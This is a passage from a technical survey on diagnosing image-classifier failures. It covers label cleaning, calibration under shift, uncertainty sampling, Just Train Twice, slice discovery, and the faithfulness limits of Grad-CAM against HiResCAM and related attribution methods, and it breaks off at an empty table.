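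For eleven of these settings, they also compared ways of choosing which images to remove. Average accuracy was 90.3% after removing the images flagged by confident learning, 90.2% after removing those flagged by the label-swap audit, and 85.8% after removing the highest-loss images. There was no clear difference between the first two, even though confident learning wrongly flagged more images. But all these networks were trained well past their best test accuracy, until they had memorised the wrong labels. Stopping training earlier would probably have achieved part of the gain without removing any images.

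When a dataset has fewer label errors, removing them improves the model less, and that improvement is harder to separate from the effect of a cleaner test set. Al-azzawi and colleagues removed confirmed errors from the test sets first, and then from the training sets as well. The table shows the share of characters that the models got wrong.

| Dataset | Training errors found | Original data | Clean test set only | Clean training and test sets |
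|---|---|---|---|---|
| West African manuscripts (Ajami) | 8.5% | 10.59% | 9.42% | 8.78% |
| Historical Arabic (Muharaf) | 6.4% | 10.11% | 8.47% | 8.26% |
| Pashto (PHTI) | 1.3% | 8.22% | 7.42% | 7.33% |
| Urdu (NUST-UHWR) | 0.03% | 6.70% | 6.42% | 6.45% |

Most of the improvement came from no longer evaluating the model against bad labels. Retraining on clean data brought a noticeable gain only for the West African manuscripts, where it accounted for 0.64 of the 1.81-point improvement. The paper's significance tests compare the first and last results, so they don't show whether retraining alone made a reliable difference.

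Hao and colleagues report 96.3% accuracy for a pair of ImageNet models on cleaned test images, up from 90.1% on the originals. They didn't retrain any model. Part of the rise would have occurred even if every removed label had been right, because the cleaning removed images whose labels didn't match the predictions of two other strong models.

On RVL-CDIP, retraining on the reviewers' corrected labels raised accuracy by 2.2 to 2.8 points for every retrained model, measured on the corrected test labels both times. The reviewers had checked the whole dataset, and correcting only the short list from confident learning would probably have raised accuracy much less. The test labels needed correcting too. LayoutLMv3, trained on the original labels, scored 94.8% on the original test set and 94.6% on the corrected one, because repeating the labeling errors counted as correct on the original. After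 retraining, it scored 97.5% on the corrected test set. A builder who corrects only the training labels may see a much smaller gain on the old test labels, or even a lower score.

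## Confident errors and the choice of new data to collect

Correcting labels doesn't change which images are in a dataset, and the selection of images can itself be the problem. Suppose every photograph of a gila woodpecker contains a cactus and no other bird's photograph does. The model quickly learns to predict "gila woodpecker" from the cactus, so all these photographs get high self-confidence and large margins from early in training, and none is flagged as suspect. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the held-out woodpecker photographs contain cactuses too.

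Gaps in the dataset's coverage are just as hard to see. Only images in the dataset get a score, so a kind of kitchen that nobody photographed has none. If the dataset has only one or two images of a kind of kitchen, they will probably score badly and look like label errors.

Confidence scores on the training set can't reveal a mismatch between the training images and the images users submit either, because they don't cover users' images. A builder who can get unlabelled photographs from users could run the model on them and see whether its confidence drops, but it often stays high despite a mismatch.

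### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Researchers have known for years that calibration worsens when images differ from the training data. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration worsens even when accuracy is partly preserved, and Guillory and colleagues found that confidence-based estimates of accuracy also become less reliable.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the effect on satellite and aerial photographs. They kept 16 image networks fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of each for four datasets. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The table shows average accuracy.

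| Corruption | None | Severity 3 of 5 | Severity 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. On clean images, the expected calibration error was below 0.04 on average. Under cloud of severity 3, it was above 0.2 for all but one network, and almost every model was overconfident. At severity 5 the cloud covers the whole picture, so we can't expect high accuracy, but a calibrated model would have low confidence.

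Temperature scaling made almost no difference because its constant came from clean images. For networks pretrained on satellite images, the error under cloud of severity 3 was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging five classifiers helped only partly. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. The benefit shrank towards zero as the corruption got worse, and for a few networks it turned negative. A builder who checked only the user photographs with the least confident predictions could therefore miss many of the errors.

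Results from real shifts are more encouraging. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as new hospital scanners, locations or tissue stains. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and combining three models improved calibration further. Adding about one unrelated texture picture for every ten ordinary images used for calibration also helped single models, but it often harmed combined ones. Better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on familiar ones.

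These measures make confidence more trustworthy on average. They don't tell the builder which images the training set lacks.

### Uncertainty sampling

A builder with many unlabelled images may be able to pay for labels on only a few. Uncertainty sampling, a common form of active learning, spends the money on the images the model is least sure of:

1. Label a small random sample and train a model on it.
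2. Run the model on the remaining images, called the pool, and compute an uncertainty u(x) for each image x.
3. Label the images with the highest u(x), add them to the training set and retrain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the money runs out.

There are several ways to define u(x). *ActiveAugment* (2026) describes least-confidence and margin sampling, and a third common choice is entropy:

```
Least confidence:  u(x) = 1 − p₁(x)
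Margin sampling:   u(x) = −[p₁(x) − p₂(x)]
Entropy:           u(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(x) ln pᵢ(x)
```

In all three, p₁ is the highest class probability, p₂ the second highest, and so on. Margin sampling compares the two most probable classes because an unlabelled image has no recorded label to compare with.

Here are three invented photographs and the probabilities that a three-room classifier might give them:

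| Photograph | Dining room | Kitchen | Living room | Highest probability | Gap between top two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-plan kitchen and dining room | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Garage | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| Kitchen with a television | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Margin sampling ranks the open-plan room first, and the other two rules rank the garage first. Neither is a good choice, since the open-plan room has no single right label and the garage belongs to none of the classes. The kitchen with a television would teach the model that televisions also occur outside living rooms, but all three rules rank it last because the shortcut makes the model confident.

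This example is deliberately unfavourable. Many uncertain images lie near the boundary between two classes, where a label is informative, and uncertainty sampling often brings a modest gain. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), least-confidence and margin sampling both ended at 63.4% accuracy, against 61.9% for random selection. BADGE, which also selects varied images within each batch to avoid wasting labels on near-identical ones, reached 64.6%.

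### Uncertain examples that the model can't learn

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures. No method consistently beat choosing examples at random, and some did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained on the whole labelled pool and sorted the examples by dataset cartography. In their datasets, 25% to 30% of the examples had low mean self-confidence with little spread, which means the model never learned them. Label errors were too rare to explain so many. They inspected 100 of these examples, and all of them belonged to a few recognisable kinds. Some questions required the model to read text in the picture, and others needed outside knowledge or had several valid answers. They call such groups collective outliers. The models were unsure about these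 examples, so the selection methods kept choosing them, especially in the early rounds.

When the researchers removed half the pool, including most of these outliers, active learning became up to two or three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing less of the pool helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers did harm, but they may not explain the whole gain, since they made up at most 30% of the pool and so at least two fifths of the removed examples were something else. There was also little to gain on VQA-2, the largest natural dataset, where labelling the whole pool instead of half of it raised accuracy by only 2%. Model builders couldn't use the procedure themselves, because it needs the labels that active learning is meant to avoid collecting.

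Newer tests give mixed results. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many ways of measuring uncertainty. Margin sampling was the best selection rule on CIFAR-10, but much of the top methods' lead came from averaging several networks, which also helped when the selection was random. On two tabular datasets, nothing beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most of the more elaborate methods didn't beat the ordinary network with random selection.

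Uncertainty sampling seems least reliable when the new data differs from the old, which is when a builder most needs help. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested it on materials unlike those in the training data and found that random selection did as well or better. *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (2025) reports that standard methods also often fail when the pool contains classes the model wasn't trained on, like the garage.

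Another worry is that people may mislabel the same images that confuse the model. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) tested this on three tabular datasets. With clean labels, margin sampling raised balanced accuracy, averaged over the course of labelling, by 1.09 to 1.77 percentage points. The researchers then added label errors, either at random or mostly to difficult examples. Errors on difficult examples reduced this gain more than random errors did at six of eight error rates on one dataset, but at none on the other two.

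The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing any selection method with several runs of random selection, because results from random selection alone have differed by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. It also advises keeping a representative test set separate from the selected images. A test set full of difficult images would distort estimates of the model's accuracy and calibration in use.

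### Lack of data and real ambiguity

More labels can help with the kitchen with stools, because the model has seen few like it, but they can't help with an open-plan room that could be either a kitchen or a dining room. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data aleatoric. A single model's confidence doesn't distinguish them, since a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes may result from either.

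One way to separate them is to train several models and see whether they disagree:

disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

H is the entropy from the previous formula. If two models both give 0.5 to "kitchen" and 0.5 to "dining room", both terms are 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If one model gives 0.95 to "kitchen" and the other gives 0.95 to "dining room", the average is again 0.5 for each class, but each model's entropy is only 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.49. In the first case the models agree that the image is ambiguous, whereas in the second they have learned different rules, and a label could show which is right. A method called BALD selects images by this measure, but instead of several models it uses one network with random parts switched off.

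Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty, which also includes ambiguity, was a better guide to what to label than epistemic uncertainty on the tabular datasets and at least as good on CIFAR-10, although in theory epistemic uncertainty should be better. They suggest that ambiguity is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful, and that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be too poor. The disagreement measure also can't help if every model has learned the same shortcut, because they will all classify the kitchen with a television as a living room.

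Asking several people is a more direct check for ambiguity. Hofman and colleagues use the distribution of annotators' votes to approximate the true probabilities. If ten people split evenly between "kitchen" and "dining room", collecting more open-plan rooms won't make the answer clearer, and a soft label would fit better. If all ten say "kitchen" but the model gives that label a confidence of only 0.5, similar photographs are worth collecting. The votes can still mislead if annotators all miss the same thing, as they may have with redness on dark skin.

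### Whether to remove or upweight low-confidence examples

Label cleaning removes training examples that the model gets wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give such examples more weight instead, because they are often the ones in which a shortcut fails. The method has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, and collect every training example it misclassifies. This is the error set.
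2. Train a new model on all the data, counting each example in the error set λ times, where λ is a number the builder chooses.

As in label cleaning, the first stage has to stop before the network memorises its labels, or the error set would be empty.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. In CelebA, few men are blond. The other two datasets contain text. In MultiNLI, negation words are more common when the two sentences contradict each other, and in CivilComments, comments that mention certain groups of people are more often toxic. The "worst group" is the combination of label and shortcut feature with the lowest accuracy.

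| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Average, ordinary training | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

Accuracy on the worst group improved every time, though average accuracy fell somewhat. Deleting every example the model misclassified could have done a lot of damage on CelebA, because those examples included 94.7% of the training images of blond men, the worst group. That is about 1,300 of the 1,387 pictures that contradict the shortcut.

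But most examples in the error set aren't from the worst group. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and 19.1% of the error set. Landbirds on water, which also contradict the shortcut, are overrepresented too. So are waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the dataset. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The mix of groups seems to matter more than the particular images, which suggests that collecting new photographs of the same kinds could also help.

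The method requires choosing λ and the length of the first stage, which Liu and colleagues did using validation images labelled by group. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, 119 group-labelled validation images were enough for tuning, but half as many were not. A builder who already suspects a particular shortcut therefore needs to label few images, but the method doesn't discover the shortcut. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) presents a later method that compares favourably with this one but also needs group labels, at least for validation.

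If a dataset contains both label errors and shortcuts, examples with the same low score can require opposite actions. Suppose it has 1,000 photographs of rooms with televisions. Of these, 950 are correctly labelled living rooms, 20 are correctly labelled bedrooms, and 30 are living rooms mislabelled "bedroom". A model that uses only the television gives each photograph a probability of 0.95 for "living room" and 0.05 for "bedroom". All 50 photographs labelled "bedroom" then have a self-confidence of 0.05.

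| What the builder does with the 50 | Weight on "living room" | Weight on "bedroom", correct | Weight on "bedroom", wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 20 | 30 |
| Remove them all | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Count each 20 times | 950 | 400 | 600 |
| Correct the 30 errors and count each real bedroom 49 times | 980 | 980 | 0 |

Removing all 50 photographs eliminates the errors, but the shortcut then always works on the remaining data, since every television left is in a living room. Counting each photograph 20 times breaks the shortcut, but 60% of the weight on "bedroom" comes from living rooms. The last option fixes both problems and requires someone to look at only 50 photographs. New pictures of bedrooms with televisions would be better still, because counting 20 photographs 49 times may lead the model to memorise them.

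The real bedrooms and the mislabelled living rooms won't always get the same scores, because a model that had also learned to recognise beds would score the real bedrooms higher. But the scores separate the two groups less well as the model relies more on the shortcut.

### Searching for confident errors

The low-scoring bedrooms can be found because their labels contradict the model's predictions, but a confident error in a pool of unlabelled images has no label to reveal it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces such errors to biased training data and proposes a way to search for them with the help of a person who knows the right answers. The search first groups images with similar features and similar confidence. The person labels a few images from different groups, and the search then selects more images from groups that have produced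 errors while still sampling the others. If the model confidently mislabels one kitchen with a television, the search can look for more such kitchens.

*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022), which deals with predictions of students' success, points out that a second model trained to predict where the first one fails may lack the same knowledge as the first.

Other methods look for images unlike the training data. Lehmann and colleagues suggest replacing confidence as the warning sign with a measure based on the network's internal representation of an image, such as its distance from the nearest training images. Hofman and colleagues found that several networks combined were clearly better than one at telling ImageNet pictures from unrelated ones. Such methods could find the garage, but they may miss the kitchen with a television if the network represents it much like a living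 room.

### Grouping failures into slices

After finding some of a model's errors, a builder can use a slice discovery algorithm to look for what they have in common. The algorithm tries to sort images into slices, which are groups of similar-looking images with a high error rate. It starts with labelled images that the model hasn't trained on and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It then clusters the images by their embeddings and the model's errors. A person looks at each slice and describes it, and the description can guide which new images to collect.

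In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are right. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two algorithms, PlaneSpot and Domino, on images of five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 images each and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. Some slices were random samples of errors, used as a baseline.

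The researchers then searched for images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
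| Images (of 20) that fit the description | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino clearly beat the random errors, but PlaneSpot's lead over them was not statistically significant. Both algorithms produced slices that were easier to describe, but this didn't make the descriptions more reliable. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, only 60% were correct, about the same as for the two algorithms overall.

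Johnson and colleagues suspect this comes from how the algorithms choose images. If a model finds 70% of trains in stations and 70% of all trains, an algorithm can still group 20 missed trains in stations. "Trains in stations" would describe the slice perfectly, but collecting more of them would address a weakness that doesn't exist. A builder can guard against this by looking up other images that fit the description, including those the model gets right.

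People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice. Their descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms, and all three differed for 30%. The students had training in machine learning, but builders who know their data well might do better.

Like a confusion matrix, slice discovery can reveal a shortcut only if some test images contradict it. *Domino* (2022), which introduced the better of the two algorithms, uses datasets in which a label and another attribute are correlated to a chosen degree. If the correlation were perfect in the test images too, the shortcut would cause no errors for the algorithm to group.

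### Choosing new images with Sprite

Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, studied people choosing new images for a model. Their system, Sprite, trains image models on video footage. It has two displays for finding frames that the model gets wrong:

- The timeline plots the model's confidence over the course of a video, so users can look for sudden dips and for stretches where the prediction keeps changing.
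- The scatterplot compares two models. If one classifies a frame as containing no worker and the other detects a worker, at least one of them is wrong.

The timeline mostly leads users to uncertain predictions. The scatterplot can also expose a confident error, provided that the other model doesn't share it.

Twenty employees of a large technology company took part. About a third had used machine learning for image tasks. They searched 40 minutes of footage from a construction site for errors by models with over 90% accuracy. All had a search tool, and half also had the displays. A researcher helped both groups write queries. Each participant spent 20 minutes on a model that classified workers by their size in the picture and 20 on one that detected workers.

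Song and colleagues sorted the participants' explanations for the errors into 11 patterns, such as motion blur or poor light. In the classification task, the group with the displays found an average of 20.3 images per pattern, compared with 6.4 for the other group. In the detection task, the averages were 32.5 and 14.5. The group with the displays also found some rare patterns that the other group missed, and rated the work as less mentally demanding.

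The number of images probably overstates the benefit. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and the timeline makes it easy to collect many from the same few seconds, so ten more frames may add little information. The wider range of patterns is more promising, although the patterns were the participants' untested guesses about why the model had failed.

Song and colleagues decided against retraining the models because it would have made the 90-minute sessions much longer, so it is unknown whether the chosen frames would have improved accuracy. Because random selection often does as well as deliberate selection, a fair test would retrain one copy of the model on the chosen frames and another on the same number of random ones.

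## What Grad-CAM can highlight: proofs and tests on constructed networks

Confidence scores can pick out images worth checking, but they don't show which part of an image led to the prediction. Developers use Grad-CAM for that, although it doesn't always highlight the regions the network used. This is because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, while later layers may use different parts of the same map differently.

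### One weight for a whole feature map

The smallest example has one feature map with two cells. The next layer multiplies the left cell by 1 and the right cell by 0, then adds the results to get the class's raw score.

| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Weight in the next layer, which is also the gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient (0.5) × activation | 0.5 | 1.5 |
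| HiResCAM: the cell's own gradient × activation | 1 | 0 |

The right cell has no effect on the score, which would still be 1 if that cell's activation rose from 3 to 300, but Grad-CAM gives it three times as much heat as the left cell. Software usually rescales the values before displaying them. If it sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, the left cell shows no heat, even though it is the only one that affects the score.

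Averaging the gradients can also leave the map blank. With weights of 1 and −1, the average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM highlights nothing, even though the left cell raises the score by 1 and the right cell lowers it by 3.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe this flaw and propose HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient. They prove that HiResCAM is exact if the last feature maps are followed by only one fully connected layer, in which every input has its own weight. A cell's gradient is then its weight, so gradient times activation is the amount the cell adds to the score.

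Whether Grad-CAM is also exact depends on how the network ends:

| Layers after the last feature maps | Examples | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each map, then one fully connected layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Exact, same as CAM | Exact, same as CAM |
| One fully connected layer with a weight for every cell | Modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 in the paper's experiments | Can highlight cells that have no effect | Exact |
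| Several fully connected layers | VGG | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap for the last feature maps of an ordinary ResNet, so there is no benefit in switching to HiResCAM. HiResCAM may still be a sensible choice for networks that the proof doesn't cover. For example, *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses it to explain the predictions of a Faster R-CNN that detects animals in aerial photographs and has several layers after the one the heatmap comes from.

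### Why a better-looking map can be less accurate

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on everyday photographs, using networks they had modified so that the maps would differ. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps from the modified ResNet, without saying which method had produced which map. In 18 of the 20 object classes, workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM.

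For these networks, however, HiResCAM provably gives the right contributions. Grad-CAM looked better because its averaging tends to highlight more of the object, including parts the network didn't use.

Overlap with the object is therefore no better a test of Grad-CAM than of CAM. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks instead of the train and gets a low overlap score. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap can help assess a network once the explanation method has been proved exact, but can't show whether the method is right.

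The flaw can also make a network appear to use a shortcut that it doesn't use. In examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Someone who trusted the Grad-CAM maps might have looked for a fault in the training data. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

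### Heat in a part of the image that can't matter

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests Grad-CAM on networks in which part of the image can't affect the prediction. Any highlighting in that part is an error, so errors can be identified without guessing what the correct map would look like.

Their theorem concerns a small, untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block of cells, and one fully connected layer. The weights are random, except those for the lower half of the feature maps, which are zero. They prove that if the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM heat is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half. The guaranteed minimum grows with the number of filters and the brightness of the image at that point.

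"Expected" in this theorem means averaged over all random settings of the weights. In an untrained network, the weighted sum at any one cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM keeps heat out of the inaccessible half, but it doesn't show how much heat a trained network's map would have there. It also doesn't cover an ordinary ResNet, where the averaging step gives every cell of a map the same weight.

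Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore also trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers fixed the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero. The top five rows still carry some information from lower in the image, because each cell depends on a wide patch of pixels. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, have no influence on the output. The network was still a reasonably good classifier. It got 66.5% of validation images right, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

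The researchers made two sets of 100 test images, each image with an animal in the accessible part and another of the same kind in the strip below. One set joins pieces of two photographs, and the other contains AI-generated pictures of stacked animals. To score a heatmap, they divided its magnitude within the strip by its total magnitude, where magnitude is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The correct score is 0%, and a uniform heatmap would score 49%.

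| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

In a map that scores 22.7, the strip contains about 5% of the sum of squared values, so the scores are not shares of the heat, and most of the heat is still in the part that can matter. Grad-CAM's scores vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on the joined photographs. The filters can respond to the second animal in the strip, so ordinary photographs might produce less heat there.

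The result still shows that the flaw remains after training and that avoiding gradients isn't enough to fix it. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM get their weights by changing the image or removing a feature map and measuring the effect on the score, but they also use one weight per map and do only slightly better than Grad-CAM.

Although HiResCAM gets a perfect score, it gives no heat to any cell in the bottom nine rows, so the lower 61% of the image is blank once the map is enlarged. Only 24% of the image is unable to influence the prediction, so about 37% can influence it but never gets any heat. A blank area in a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored that part of the image. Even where HiResCAM is exact, it is exact about cells in the last feature maps, and a cell can carry information from well outside the patch of image it appears to cover.

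### What randomisation checks can rule out

A network with an inaccessible region has to be built specially. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two checks that work with ordinary networks:

- **Parameter randomisation:** Replace the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back, and see whether the heatmap changes.
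- **Label randomisation:** Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

If the heatmap barely changes, a developer can't use it to find out much about what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation, which draws sharp outlines, failed this way. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those outlines by a Grad-CAM map. Their output looked much like that of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A viewer could easily mistake such a picture for an explanation, because the edges of an object look like sensible things to highlight.

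Grad-CAM passed both checks, but how clearly it passed depends on how one compares the maps. On ImageNet, one of the similarity measures Adebayo and colleagues used, which compares the structure of two images, stayed high for Grad-CAM too as they randomised the weights.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the network. Grad-CAM can pass even when the original map puts most of its heat on a cell with no effect, as in the two-cell example. Suppose randomisation changes the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.2 and −0.6. The average gradient becomes −0.2, so both cells get negative values, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. The heatmap changes from mostly lit to blank, so the method passes. Adebayo and colleagues present their checks as a way to rule methods out, not to certify the ones that pass.

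Failing the parameter-randomisation test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the result depends on the data and the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed and its maps highlighted that object. If an image has a single object in the middle, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, which makes it hard to tell whether the method is at fault.

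### Coarse grids and smooth pictures

A Grad-CAM heatmap is coarse even when every value in it is correct. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps are often only 7 by 7, so each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. In a photograph of a whole room, one square could include both the edge of a television and part of the shelf beside it, and the heatmap can't show which mattered.

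The smooth outline of a typical heatmap comes from enlarging the map. According to *Winsor-CAM* (2025), most Grad-CAM software uses bilinear interpolation by default, which blends neighbouring values. Copying the nearest value instead gives visible blocks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found blocks even with bilinear interpolation, in maps from three newer networks. The blocks' edges followed the borders of the 7-by-7 grid and were unrelated to the objects. A developer who judges the shape of a highlighted area, as some experts in the interviews did, may be judging an effect of the interpolation.

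*Does Explainability Transfer?* also points out that coarse maps can do well on the Pointing Game, a test that counts a success if the map's hottest point lies on the object. When the object is large and central, a vague blob in the middle of the image often passes.

Taking the map from an earlier layer gives a finer grid, for example 56 by 56. But *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that such maps are often noisy and less specific to one class, because early layers respond to edges and textures. Several methods combine early and late layers to get some of the benefits of each. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes many methods for producing sharper maps, including LayerCAM and Poly-CAM. Some of the reported gains are in overlap with objects or in human preference, which don't show that a sharper map represents the network more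 accurately.

### Two accurate networks with different heatmaps

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found a large disagreement between heatmaps. They trained networks to classify wafer maps, which are small images showing where the faulty chips lie on a disc of silicon. The nine classes include a cluster in the centre, a ring around the edge, a scratch and no defect pattern. Two of the networks, a ResNet18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet121, reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of about 90%.

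The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. The DenseNet's maps usually had one in a lower corner. Neither blob followed the shape of the defect, and the two networks' maps for the same wafer rarely highlighted the same quarter. Jia and colleagues checked for common programming mistakes, such as zero gradients or the wrong output score, and found none.

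This could reflect a real difference between the networks. Two equally accurate models can use different evidence, especially if several features carry the same information, so their heatmaps can disagree even when both are correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, a complete ranking of their importance can't be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models.

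But a real difference can't explain why the blobs barely moved. A network that used only the upper left corner could hardly tell a central cluster from a ring or a scratch with 90% balanced accuracy. Jia and colleagues also tested the maps directly by setting pixels to zero, hottest first, and recording how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell. The score is the area under this probability curve, and lower is better. For comparison, they removed pixels in random order and in the order given by RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records the effect on the prediction.

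| Order of removal | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.508 |
| RISE | 0.091 | 0.130 |

Both networks depended heavily on particular pixels that RISE found but Grad-CAM missed. In one example with a central cluster, covering parts of the wafer showed that the DenseNet was sensitive to the centre, but its Grad-CAM map highlighted the lower left. The Grad-CAM maps are therefore misleading about location, whether or not the two networks also differ in what they use. Comparing the two networks' RISE maps for the same wafers would be a better way to look for such a difference.

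The small size of the grid is a more likely cause than the single-weight flaw. If the ResNet kept its usual ending, its Grad-CAM maps give the correct contribution of each cell. But the wafer images are only 64 by 64 pixels, and standard versions of both networks shrink an image 32-fold in each direction, which leaves a grid of 2 by 2 cells. A map with four cells can do little more than mark a quarter of the wafer, and a central cluster lies partly in all four. Each cell also depends on much of the image, so the upper left cell can contribute most to the score even when the evidence is elsewhere.

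These figures don't show that Grad-CAM is generally no better than chance, because the result of such a test depends on the data and on what replaces the removed pixels. When Jia and colleagues set pixels to zero, the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps came third among the four combinations of network and heatmap method. When they blurred the pixels instead, those maps had the best score. On photographs of industrial products, with larger images and pretrained networks, Grad-CAM did much better than RISE for both networks (0.413 against 0.886 for the ResNet). A builder would therefore have to repeat the test on their own images.

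### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Grad-CAM's problems might seem to be a reason to switch to a method with firmer mathematical foundations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular feature-attribution method, both satisfy two conditions that people often cite in their favour:

- **Completeness:** The attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its output for a baseline, such as a black image or the average over the training data.
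- **Linearity:** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with both properties can fail at the basic task of determining whether a slight change to a feature would change the output. To see why, suppose a model f has a single feature x, the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0), regardless of f's values between 0 and 1.

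| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Attribution | Does a small change matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
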